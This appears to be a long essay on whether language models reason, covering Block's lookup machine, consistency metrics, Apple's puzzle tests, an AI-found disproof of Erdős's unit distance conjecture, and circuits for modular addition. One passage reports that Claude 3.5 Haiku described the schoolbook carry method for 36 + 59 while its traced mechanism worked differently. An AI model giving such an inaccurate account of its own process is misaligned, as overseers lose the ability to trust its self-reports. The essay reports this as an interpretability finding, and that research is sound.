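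Block's argument excludes at least one way of producing sensible replies but leaves room for many others. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and only later discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what the lookup machine lacks, beyond a "richness" that may have to do with general principles for learning and solving problems.

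### Size, authorship and novelty

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block gives a rough estimate himself. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the number of possible strings is

$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. Someone could amend the definition to require that the replies come from a process that avoids this explosive growth. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, had described averting it as the task of intelligence. But the amended definition mentions the internal process, so anyone who adopts it has accepted Block's main point.

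That answer works for definitions, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know about an actual machine, because she can be sure it isn't Block's.

Another reply is that the intelligence in these conversations belongs to whoever compiled the tape, and Block agrees. If the machine prints a clever pun, the programmers may be able to say which of them thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He doesn't think this lets us credit every machine's intelligence to its designers. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could give replies that its designers never thought of, and its intelligence would be its own, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents.

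Language models are harder to classify than Block's machine. People wrote the text that the models learned from, but no engineer chose the reply to a particular prompt. Millière and Buckner point out that the models aren't literally "Blockheads", as philosophers call machines like Block's, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This rules out looking up every reply in a stored list, but it doesn't establish reasoning. ELIZA could also print new sentences. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", it could later ask whether another remark had to do with her boyfriend making her come there. Nobody had written that question in advance, and ELIZA produced it by swapping the pronouns in her earlier sentence.

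### Behaviour as evidence of a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that we can talk to a language model to find out whether it reasons. They start from the everyday observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then claim that anything that reliably gives correct answers knows things, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering a question is also an action on their view, and actions come with intentions, which come with goals. Finally, they say that anything that can choose actions that achieve its goals and answers that fit the questions can reason.

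Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence for a mind and don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way. Their view is therefore compatible with Block's machine, which answers questions perfectly but has no beliefs. Similarly, if we see a man with a knife standing over a corpse, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to be less confident. A sceptic about language models would have to identify something that Block's machine lacks, argue that minds need it, and show that language models lack it too.

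This is a good reply to an argument that relies only on logical possibility, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. Cappelen and Dever put the reliability of human mind detection at well over 99 per cent. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, and they say that ELIZA fooled people only briefly. But people built up that record when almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Engineers train language models on human text, so we should expect the models to sound like people whether or not they reason like people. Sounding like a person is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning in a language model than it was in the cases behind that record.

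Cappelen and Dever also argue that researchers could fail to find reasoning inside a model that does reason. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the full rules of grammar. In conversation she relies on quick shortcuts, and when her brain is less busy, the module checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. They say she follows the rules of grammar, even though a scan taken while she speaks would show only the shortcuts. The corrections could even come from outside her head, from a linguist. Similarly, a model's steps of modus ponens might happen somewhere researchers aren't looking.

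This seems too permissive. Block's programmers checked every line on the tape, so Blockhead's replies conform to logic because people outside it applied the rules. If outside correction is enough for following a rule, Blockhead follows modus ponens. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the correction has to give the speaker shortcuts that work on new sentences, which the tape can't provide. But then following a rule would depend partly on what is inside the speaker, and researchers could look for those shortcuts.

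Cappelen and Dever also don't think that finding a mechanism is enough. Researchers may find part of an image network that responds most strongly to a certain pattern of pixels, and call it a snout detector because the pattern looks to them like a dog's snout. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the pattern represent a snout for the network. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that she was thinking about Argentina. Their objection is fair, but it means researchers need more evidence about what the parts of a network represent, and it isn't a reason to stop looking inside.

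### Scoring a model's consistency

One can also set minds aside and measure how closely a model's answers conform to logic. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes two measures that use only the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. Write $\kappa(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the text $x$, and let $t$ be a rewording that preserves the logic of $x$. A model is approximately transformation-invariant if, for every such rewording,

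$d_{TV}(\kappa(\cdot \mid x), \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))) \le \epsilon$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. A model is inferentially invariant for a rule such as modus ponens if

$\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$

whenever $y$ follows from $x$ by that rule, and if this also holds when $x$ is reworded. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean greater consistency.

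Suppose a model reads "All whales are mammals. Moby is a whale. So Moby is a" and gives "mammal" a probability of 0.95. After "Moby is a whale. Every whale is a mammal. So Moby is a", it gives "mammal" only 0.70. So $\epsilon$ must be at least the difference, 0.25. It could be as high as 0.30 if the two wordings split their remaining probability among different tokens, with none in common. Because $\delta$ has to cover both wordings, it must be at least $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$, although 0.05 would have been enough for the first wording alone.

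Very different explanations fit these numbers. The second wording may be rarer in the training text. Or the model may have one mechanism that carries out modus ponens and another that makes recently mentioned words more likely, and the second sometimes outweighs the first. The remaining 0.30 might be on "fish", which would be a mistake, or on "whale", which also follows from the premises. If the software always selects the most probable token, the user sees "mammal" both times and notices no inconsistency.

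A perfect score would be just as hard to interpret, because Block's programmers could record "mammal" as the reply to every wording and the machine would score zero on both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Højer accepts that such measures show only how stable a model is.

He nevertheless concludes that language models don't reason. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function from the current text to probabilities for what comes next, and argues that training makes this function match the statistics of text without enforcing any logic. He prefers to say that models perform inference, in the statistical sense of generalising from data. But a theorem prover that reads a limited amount of text and prints an answer is also a function from text to probabilities, all of them 0 or 1, so the description doesn't exclude a logical mechanism. The argument about training commits the redescription fallacy.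 Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that models don't reason either. Cappelen and Dever note that nobody concluded that people have no mental lives when Kahneman and Tversky showed how far they fall short of ideal rationality.

### Whether the model was trying to answer

Tests of reasoning usually assume that the answer is an attempt to be correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is a mistake for base models, which are trained only to continue text. They compare a base model to an image classifier trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone tested how well the classifier identified patients' gender and found more errors for older patients, it would be wrong to conclude that such classifiers are biased at identifying gender, because this one wasn't trained to identify it.

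A base model is trained to produce likely text, and likely text includes mistakes. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong. A base model might therefore continue a multiple-choice question with "C", followed by an explanation of why C is incorrect. That could be an excellent continuation, but a benchmark would mark it wrong.

Correct answers can be misleading in the same way. Researchers have found a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by suppressing the name that has already appeared twice. The same method would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, the only letter that appears once, which is also the valid conclusion. But it would also give C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where the conclusion is invalid, just as cats and dogs both being animals doesn't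 make all cats dogs.

Chan and colleagues accept correctness as a fair measure for models trained to follow instructions, because that training uses examples of successful responses. Their criticism matters for interpretability because researchers have often looked for reasoning circuits in base models. It shows that a base model's wrong answer is poor evidence of inability, much as an actor's wrong sum on stage is poor evidence that he can't add. But it doesn't show that base models never work anything out, since the best way to predict the next line of a proof is sometimes to work out what follows.

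### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tests models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. They involve moving disks between pegs (the Tower of Hanoi), swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying passengers across a river. The researchers compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well or better, and used less text. On medium-sized puzzles, the chain of thought helped. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero.

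A model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi when disks are added may not have grasped the method, since the same method works with three disks and with ten. But it could also know the method and run out of room to write down the moves. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, according to its author. It objects that the tests confused reasoning with "typing" and recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a short program that generates the moves. It also objects that some of the puzzles were impossible and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is. A Tower of Hanoi solution is long but repetitive, while a river crossing may take only a few moves that are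 hard to find.

These objections undermine the inference that a model that scores zero isn't reasoning, but they don't show that the models would have passed a fairer test. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions further evidence that models can fail to reason reliably even when they have the necessary algorithm and enough computation to run it.

Apple's results also come from 2025 models, so the sizes at which those models failed shouldn't be treated as limits on current ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the failures came from a quirk in how engineers trained the older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no test results, though he said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a prominent critic of claims about AI reasoning,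 suggests that a model can follow steps only as far as its training supports. Quanta adds that newer models appear to have extended this limit, but unevenly.

Kambhampati doesn't think longer solutions would show that the models have learned the algorithm. He hypothesizes that they mostly retrieve and combine pieces of reasoning that resemble their training examples. He bases this partly on the fact that models can answer correctly even after an invalid chain of thought. If he is right, a model with more examples to draw on could solve larger puzzles using the same kind of process.

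### Right answers from shortcuts

Correct answers can also hide flaws in how a model reached them. According to Quanta, Melanie Mitchell's research at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a carefully designed set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose each puzzle shows several shapes and the intended rule is to keep the largest. If the largest shape is always red, a system that keeps the red shape will get every answer right. A puzzle with a large blue shape and a small red one would reveal the shortcut.

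Block's machine differs from a model that relies on a shortcut because it gives a sensible reply to every possible remark, so no question could expose it. A shortcut fails on some input, even if nobody has tried that input yet. Researchers can therefore catch many shortcuts with better tests, without looking inside the model, if they guess which shortcuts to test for. Interpretability could help them guess. Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason so that people can trust them, including on problems where nobody can easily verify the answer.

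### The unit distance proof

In mathematics, people can often verify the answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With three points, an equilateral triangle gives three pairs. With four, two such triangles sharing a side give five. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If $u(n)$ is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture is that $u(n) = n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The mathematician Noga Alon, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), calls this arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry and says the common belief was that Erdős was right.

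In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to the conjecture. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) recounts that a group of mathematicians then simplified and checked the argument. They established that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are infinitely many sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit-distance pairs. The conjecture is false because $\delta$ doesn't shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Alon calls the solution an outstanding achievement.

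To check the proof, the mathematicians had to establish that each step follows, but not how the model had found it. Their verdict would have been the same if a person had written the proof. Outsiders couldn't have fully inspected the model's process anyway. Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought, but Quanta notes that it was a summary that two human experts had rewritten using another OpenAI model.

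As far as anyone knows, nobody had proved this result before, so the model can't simply have looked up the proof. *Stellar Colosseum* reports that a different system, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, independently arrived at the central structure of the same solution. That system worked through fifteen rounds of exploration, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Its developers ran it after OpenAI's result and made the comparison themselves, but it suggests that quite different set-ups can lead to much the same proof.

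A program that listed every possible string of symbols and checked whether each was a valid proof would eventually find this one too, and the proof would be just as correct. But that would take far too long, so OpenAI's model must have narrowed the search somehow. Bubeck says the model reasons as a human would, while Kambhampati suspects that models like it rely on something closer to retrieval. They can both accept the proof and still disagree about how the model found it.

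## Networks that add, and which rule they follow

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof didn't need to know how OpenAI's model had found it. Addition is easy to check, and some networks that add are small enough for researchers to trace almost everything that happens inside them. Researchers have traced several since 2023, and networks with the same perfect score seem to reach their answers in different ways, though researchers disagree about how different those ways are.

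### Adding angles

Most of this work is on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Mathematicians write this as 5 + 9 = 2 (mod 12), and any other whole number can take the place of 12.

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on tasks like this soon get every training problem right but fail on new problems for a long time, then quite suddenly start getting those right too. This is called grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

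Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what changes inside the network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of today's language models, to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible problems for training and the rest for testing. The network needed about 10,000 passes through the training problems before it got nearly all the others right.

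They found that the network had arranged the numbers around circles and was adding angles. The same method works on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30° further round. On the clock, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Together these make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

A network has no protractor, so it stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

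$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$

For 5 and 9 this gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours (1 and 3) score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a second clock face, we could put each number five times as far round, so that 1 sits where 5 usually does and 2 where 10 does. The neighbours of 2 on the first face are then far from it on the second. If we add the scores from both faces, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answers get 1. The network Nanda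 and colleagues studied used five circles, and they called the corresponding spacings its key frequencies.

Several experiments support this account. The network did much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, but removing everything except those five improved its performance. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and its accuracy didn't change. These are causal interventions, so they are stronger evidence than circular patterns in the activations alone.

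Nanda and colleagues also tracked the network's change of method during training. At each stage they deleted the key frequencies and measured how well the network did on its training problems. For the first 1,400 passes the deletion made little difference, because the network was relying on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400 the deletion hurt performance more and more, although the intact network's results on the training problems stayed the same. The network started to get new problems right only after that, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

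So for thousands of passes, the network kept giving correct answers to the training problems while the mechanism that produced them changed. At first the network was something like a very small version of Block's tape, and by the end it was calculating the answers.

### Averaging instead of adding

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always find it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply information from one number by information from the other. Others had attention fixed to give every token the same weight, which makes it easy to add the two numbers' coordinates but hard to multiply them. These networks still learned to answer every problem correctly, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used a different method, the pizza.

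On the 12-hour clock, the pizza method starts from the point halfway between 5 and 9. This midpoint is in the direction 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is the 2 o'clock position, so the answer is again 2.

Doubling works because the direction of the midpoint is usually the average of the two angles, and twice the average is the sum. For 3 and 11, the average of 90° and 330° is 210°, but the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 30°. Doubling still gives the right answer, because twice 210° is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

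The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction to double. So is the midpoint of 5 and 11. The first pair should give 2 and the second should give 4, but someone who knew only the midpoint couldn't tell them apart.

The formulas show the same weakness. Write $w$ for the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on the clock. For the numbers $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the two methods give the scores

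$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$

$Q_{\text{pizza}} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cos(w(a+b-c))$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 5 and 9 it is 0.5, so the right answer scores 0.5 and its neighbours score 0.43. The right answer still scores highest, but by half the margin it has with the clock. For 4 and 10 the factor is zero, so all twelve answers tie.

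Because 59 is odd, no two numbers on a 59-hour clock are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close enough to cause errors. As with the clock, using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the problems right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

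The network also needs a way to double an angle without multiplying. Zhong and colleagues point out that

$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$

and that absolute values are easy for neurons of the common type that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The approximation is rough. At 210° the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.5. The trained networks used a more complicated version with more terms.

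### Telling the clock from the pizza

Both kinds of network give the right answer, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures other than accuracy to tell them apart. One test is to change the internal coordinates of each number slightly and see how the scores change. The pizza network uses only the midpoint, so moving the first number has the same effect as moving the second by the same amount. The clock network multiplies the coordinates, so the effect of moving one number depends on where the other one is. Zhong and colleagues called the similarity between the two effects gradient symmetricity. It was 99 per cent for their example pizza network and 33 per cent for their example clock network.

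Their other test measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. In a pizza network, this should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, because of the extra factor. The measure, called distance irrelevance, compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart with how much it varies over all pairs. A value near 0 suggests a pizza and a value near 1 suggests a clock. The two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. Zhong and colleagues also checked both formulas directly against the pizza network's scores. On each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

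Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various strengths between constant and ordinary. As the attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and some seemed to use a mixture. Most didn't clearly do either. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, as did roughly one in ten networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left open how those networks add.

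### Whether these are two methods

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are much more alike than they look. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons instead of individual ones, across hundreds of trained networks. They also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own clock and pizza networks. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a filled disc, the shape the midpoints make, whereas a real clock would produce only the rim. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

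They also recalculated the two tests. The results for networks with ordinary and constant attention overlapped considerably, and neither test always separated the two. But they rate the gap between the two kinds of network on gradient symmetricity as very strong, and they report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain small amounts of the multiplied terms that the clock needs. So ordinary attention seems to do a little of the multiplying. Their mathematical argument also assumes neurons of a particular simple form, which fits the first layer well but is still an approximation.

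Most of what Nanda and colleagues found still holds. Their network arranged numbers in circles and depended on five frequencies. Both methods end up with a point in the direction of the sum. Only the step in between, where the network combines the two numbers, is in doubt.

The other paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes the clock and the pizza as two versions of a single algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in a similar way,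 although only approximately, because the circles generally don't correspond to exact divisors. They predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched this prediction.

They compare this to breadth-first search, which visits all of a point's neighbours in a network, then all the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Two programmers may store the points differently, one in a linked list and the other in a queue, and still write the same search.

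I don't think either level of description is simply the right one. McCracken and colleagues' account explains why so many different networks need so few frequencies, but to predict which sums will be hard for a particular network, we need to know whether that network uses midpoints.

### How language models add

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three medium-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98 per cent right, and the other two got about 80 per cent.

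They found that the models represent a number as something like a position on a spring. The distance along the spring gives the number's rough size. There are several coils, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the position around each coil gives the remainder when the number is divided by that coil's period. On the coil that repeats every ten, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together these make one and a half turns, so the sum is at the halfway mark and ends in 5.

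To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with their reconstruction of the state for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the whole state for that number. So the reconstruction keeps most of the information the model uses to add, though it worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

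They conclude that all three models use the clock method. The evidence for the spring-shaped code is good. But such a code for the sum does not by itself show that a model used the clock method, because the pizza method also ends with a point in the direction of the sum.

Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a 2024 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that models rely on a collection of heuristics carried out by particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers split the addition of longer numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit position. These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that reads the coil repeating every ten would favour all answers ending in 5, for example, and someone who looked only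 at that neuron would see a heuristic.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which internal features influenced which others as the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59. There were two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

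Two such paths can give an exact answer without any carrying. If the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95. But if the first path's estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be the wrong answer, 85. A child who forgot to carry the 1 would also answer 85, so even the model's mistakes might not reveal which method it was using.

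The model's explanation is a good argument that 36 + 59 is 95 under the rule-based notion of reasoning. But if Lindsey and colleagues traced the mechanism correctly, the explanation is a false account of how the model computed the answer.

Beckmann and Queloz think this kind of mixture is typical of language models. They distinguish several levels of understanding. At the highest, which they call principled understanding, a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts, as happens when a network groks. But they argue that the more sophisticated mechanisms in a language model work alongside the crude ones instead of replacing them. So they would rather ask which mechanisms are handling a particular task in a particular model than whether language models in general understand.

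Beckmann and Queloz see this parallel use of very different mechanisms as a difference between the models and people. The contrast may be less sharp, since many people who add 36 and 59 on paper also sense that the answer should be a bit under a hundred. Still, they are right that having several mechanisms at work affects how far we can trust a model. If researchers find a good circuit for addition, that doesn't show that the circuit produced the answer to a particular sum, because a cruder mechanism may have overridden it.

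### Kripke and quus

If we say that a network adds, even badly, we assume that it is following the rule for addition. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it is hard to say what would make this true, even of a person.

Suppose a woman has never added any number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this is a mistake. According to him, the word "plus" in her mouth has always meant quus, which is defined as

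$x \oplus y = x + y$ if $x$ and $y$ are both less than 57, and $x \oplus y = 5$ otherwise.

If she wants to keep using the word as she always has, she should say 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. Her past answers can't settle this, because they all fit quus too. She might say that she learned a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together, but by "count" she may have meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

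A natural answer is that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke had two main objections. One was that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer. The other was that people are disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, the function that exactly matches her dispositions isn't addition, and she never makes a mistake when judged by that function.

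Building a machine doesn't help, because an actual machine is also finite, and its parts can melt or slip. A complete physical description of the machine covers only what its parts do. To call some of that behaviour a malfunction, we need to know what the machine is supposed to compute. We could ask its designer, but then the sceptic will ask what fact about the designer makes it true that he meant addition.

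Neural networks make the problem less far-fetched. At one stage in training, Nanda and colleagues' network answered the problems in its training set correctly and got most of the others wrong. In effect, it was computing a kind of quus. We could call it a poor adder or say that it was flawlessly computing some other function. We could also describe GPT-J in either way, since it gets nearly 2,000 of the 10,000 sums wrong.

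Engineers could train a network on ordinary addition using only numbers below 50. The largest sum in training would be 98, so ordinary addition and addition on a clock face with a hundred hours would give the same answer to every training problem. Given 68 + 57, the network would output 25 if it had learned only circles that repeat every hundred numbers. If it also tracked rough size, it might output 125.

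A researcher who had traced the circuit could predict the network's answer before anyone asked the question. Past answers can't be used this way, because they fit both addition and addition modulo 100. But if the answer were 25, we still couldn't tell from the circuit whether it was a mistake in addition or a correct answer modulo 100.

Kripke's first objection has less force against some of these networks. Addition modulo 113 is itself a finite function, with 12,769 problems, and an experimenter can test the network on all of them in a few seconds. But his objection about mistakes applies to even the smallest network as much as to a person.

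### Three replies to Kripke

The first reply is to look at idealised dispositions, meaning what the woman would say if she had unlimited time and memory and made no mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on something like this when they say that a built-in rule has to describe a mind's transitions only when it makes no performance errors.

This works for some errors. If a fault in a chip changes a network's answer once in a million runs, we can find the fault by repeating the run, without first deciding what the network is supposed to compute. Errors that occur every time are harder. Kripke also objected that nobody knows what a person with an enormously larger brain would say. If we stipulate that she would give the correct sums, we have used the rule to choose the idealisation. The same is true of the network trained on numbers below 50. We could imagine extending it to larger numbers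 by sending them round its existing circles again, which would make it an ideal adder modulo 100, or by giving it new, bigger circles, which would make it an ideal adder. Nothing in the actual network favours the second extension.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, so we should say the woman meant addition. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function she meant. David Lewis later defended a stronger view, on which some functions are more natural than others, and a function's naturalness is part of what makes it true that we mean it.

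For neural networks, simplicity matters in a more practical way, because it affects what they learn. Weight decay penalises large weights, and Beckmann and Queloz report that a network's internal complexity usually falls when it groks. This explains why training tends not to produce a network that adds correctly below 57 and outputs 5 above it. But what is simple for a network may not be simple for us. A circle that repeats every hundred numbers is simpler to build than a mechanism for sums of any size. If simplicity determines which rule the network follows, that rule may well be addition modulo 100.

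The third reply appeals to history. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for doing that, and a heart that doesn't is defective. Beckmann and Queloz describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is also a form of selection and gives a model's internal states functions in the same way. If so, a state can be used wrongly. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. If the feature's function is to represent the bridge, that was an error, regardless of what the model was disposed to say.

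This seems to me the most useful of the three replies, because it gives a standard of correctness that doesn't simply follow whatever the network does. It is less helpful outside the training range. Training selected the network in our example for giving the right answers to sums of numbers below 50, and those are also the right answers modulo 100, so its training history fits both rules. Most users would say that 25 is a mistake because the engineers wanted ordinary addition, and I think they would be right to complain. But that standard comes from the engineers' intentions, which Kripke's sceptic has already questioned.

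Kripke also described a response that he attributed to Wittgenstein and did not present as his own. It accepts that no fact about an individual settles whether she means addition, and holds that we say she does when her answers agree with those of the people around her. This is fairly close to inferentialism, which also places the standard outside the individual.

### Same function, same algorithm, same circuit

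Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realisability with brains and computers, or with Martians. Modular addition networks, which anyone can train on a laptop, also illustrate it. Two networks that get every problem right compute the same function, if we take for granted what their tokens stand for. They may still use different algorithms, as the clock and the pizza do in Zhong and colleagues' description. Two networks can also share an algorithm but differ in their circuits. For example, both might add angles, but one might use circles of spacing 14 and 35 while the other uses quite different circles and different neurons.

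Whether two networks use the same algorithm is the least settled of these, because the answer depends on how detailed the description is. Zhong and colleagues count two algorithms where McCracken and colleagues count one, and most of their disagreement is not about what any neuron does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, two paths contribute to a single answer, so there may be no single algorithm that the model used.

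Networks can also compute different functions with the same algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime number do so by adding. When the numbers are listed in a different order from the usual one, only a few frequencies appear, as in networks that add. Earlier researchers had used the usual order, which suits addition, and found nearly all the frequencies, so multiplication seemed to work in some more obscure way.

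We can see how with the prime 7. The powers of 3, modulo 7, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. So 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying these numbers is the same as adding their positions in the list, where the positions wrap around after six like the hours on a six-hour clock.

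A network that adds on a six-hour clock and a network that multiplies modulo 7 could therefore have the same weights. They would differ only in the numbers people assigned to the tokens. Someone who traced every step of the circuit without knowing what the tokens stood for couldn't tell whether the network was adding or multiplying.

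## A small XOR network and the many algorithms that fit it

Networks that give the same answers may run different algorithms, so researchers usually test for a particular algorithm with causal abstraction. This test requires that changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

### Swapping one step

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the test with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Chimpanzees can solve it, but pigeons have not managed to.

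A simplified version uses four digits, each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if the first two digits match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So the answer is yes for 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 0 1, but no for 1 1 0 1. One algorithm for this has a single intermediate variable, S, which records whether the first two digits match. It outputs yes if S is true and the last two digits match, or if S is false and they differ.

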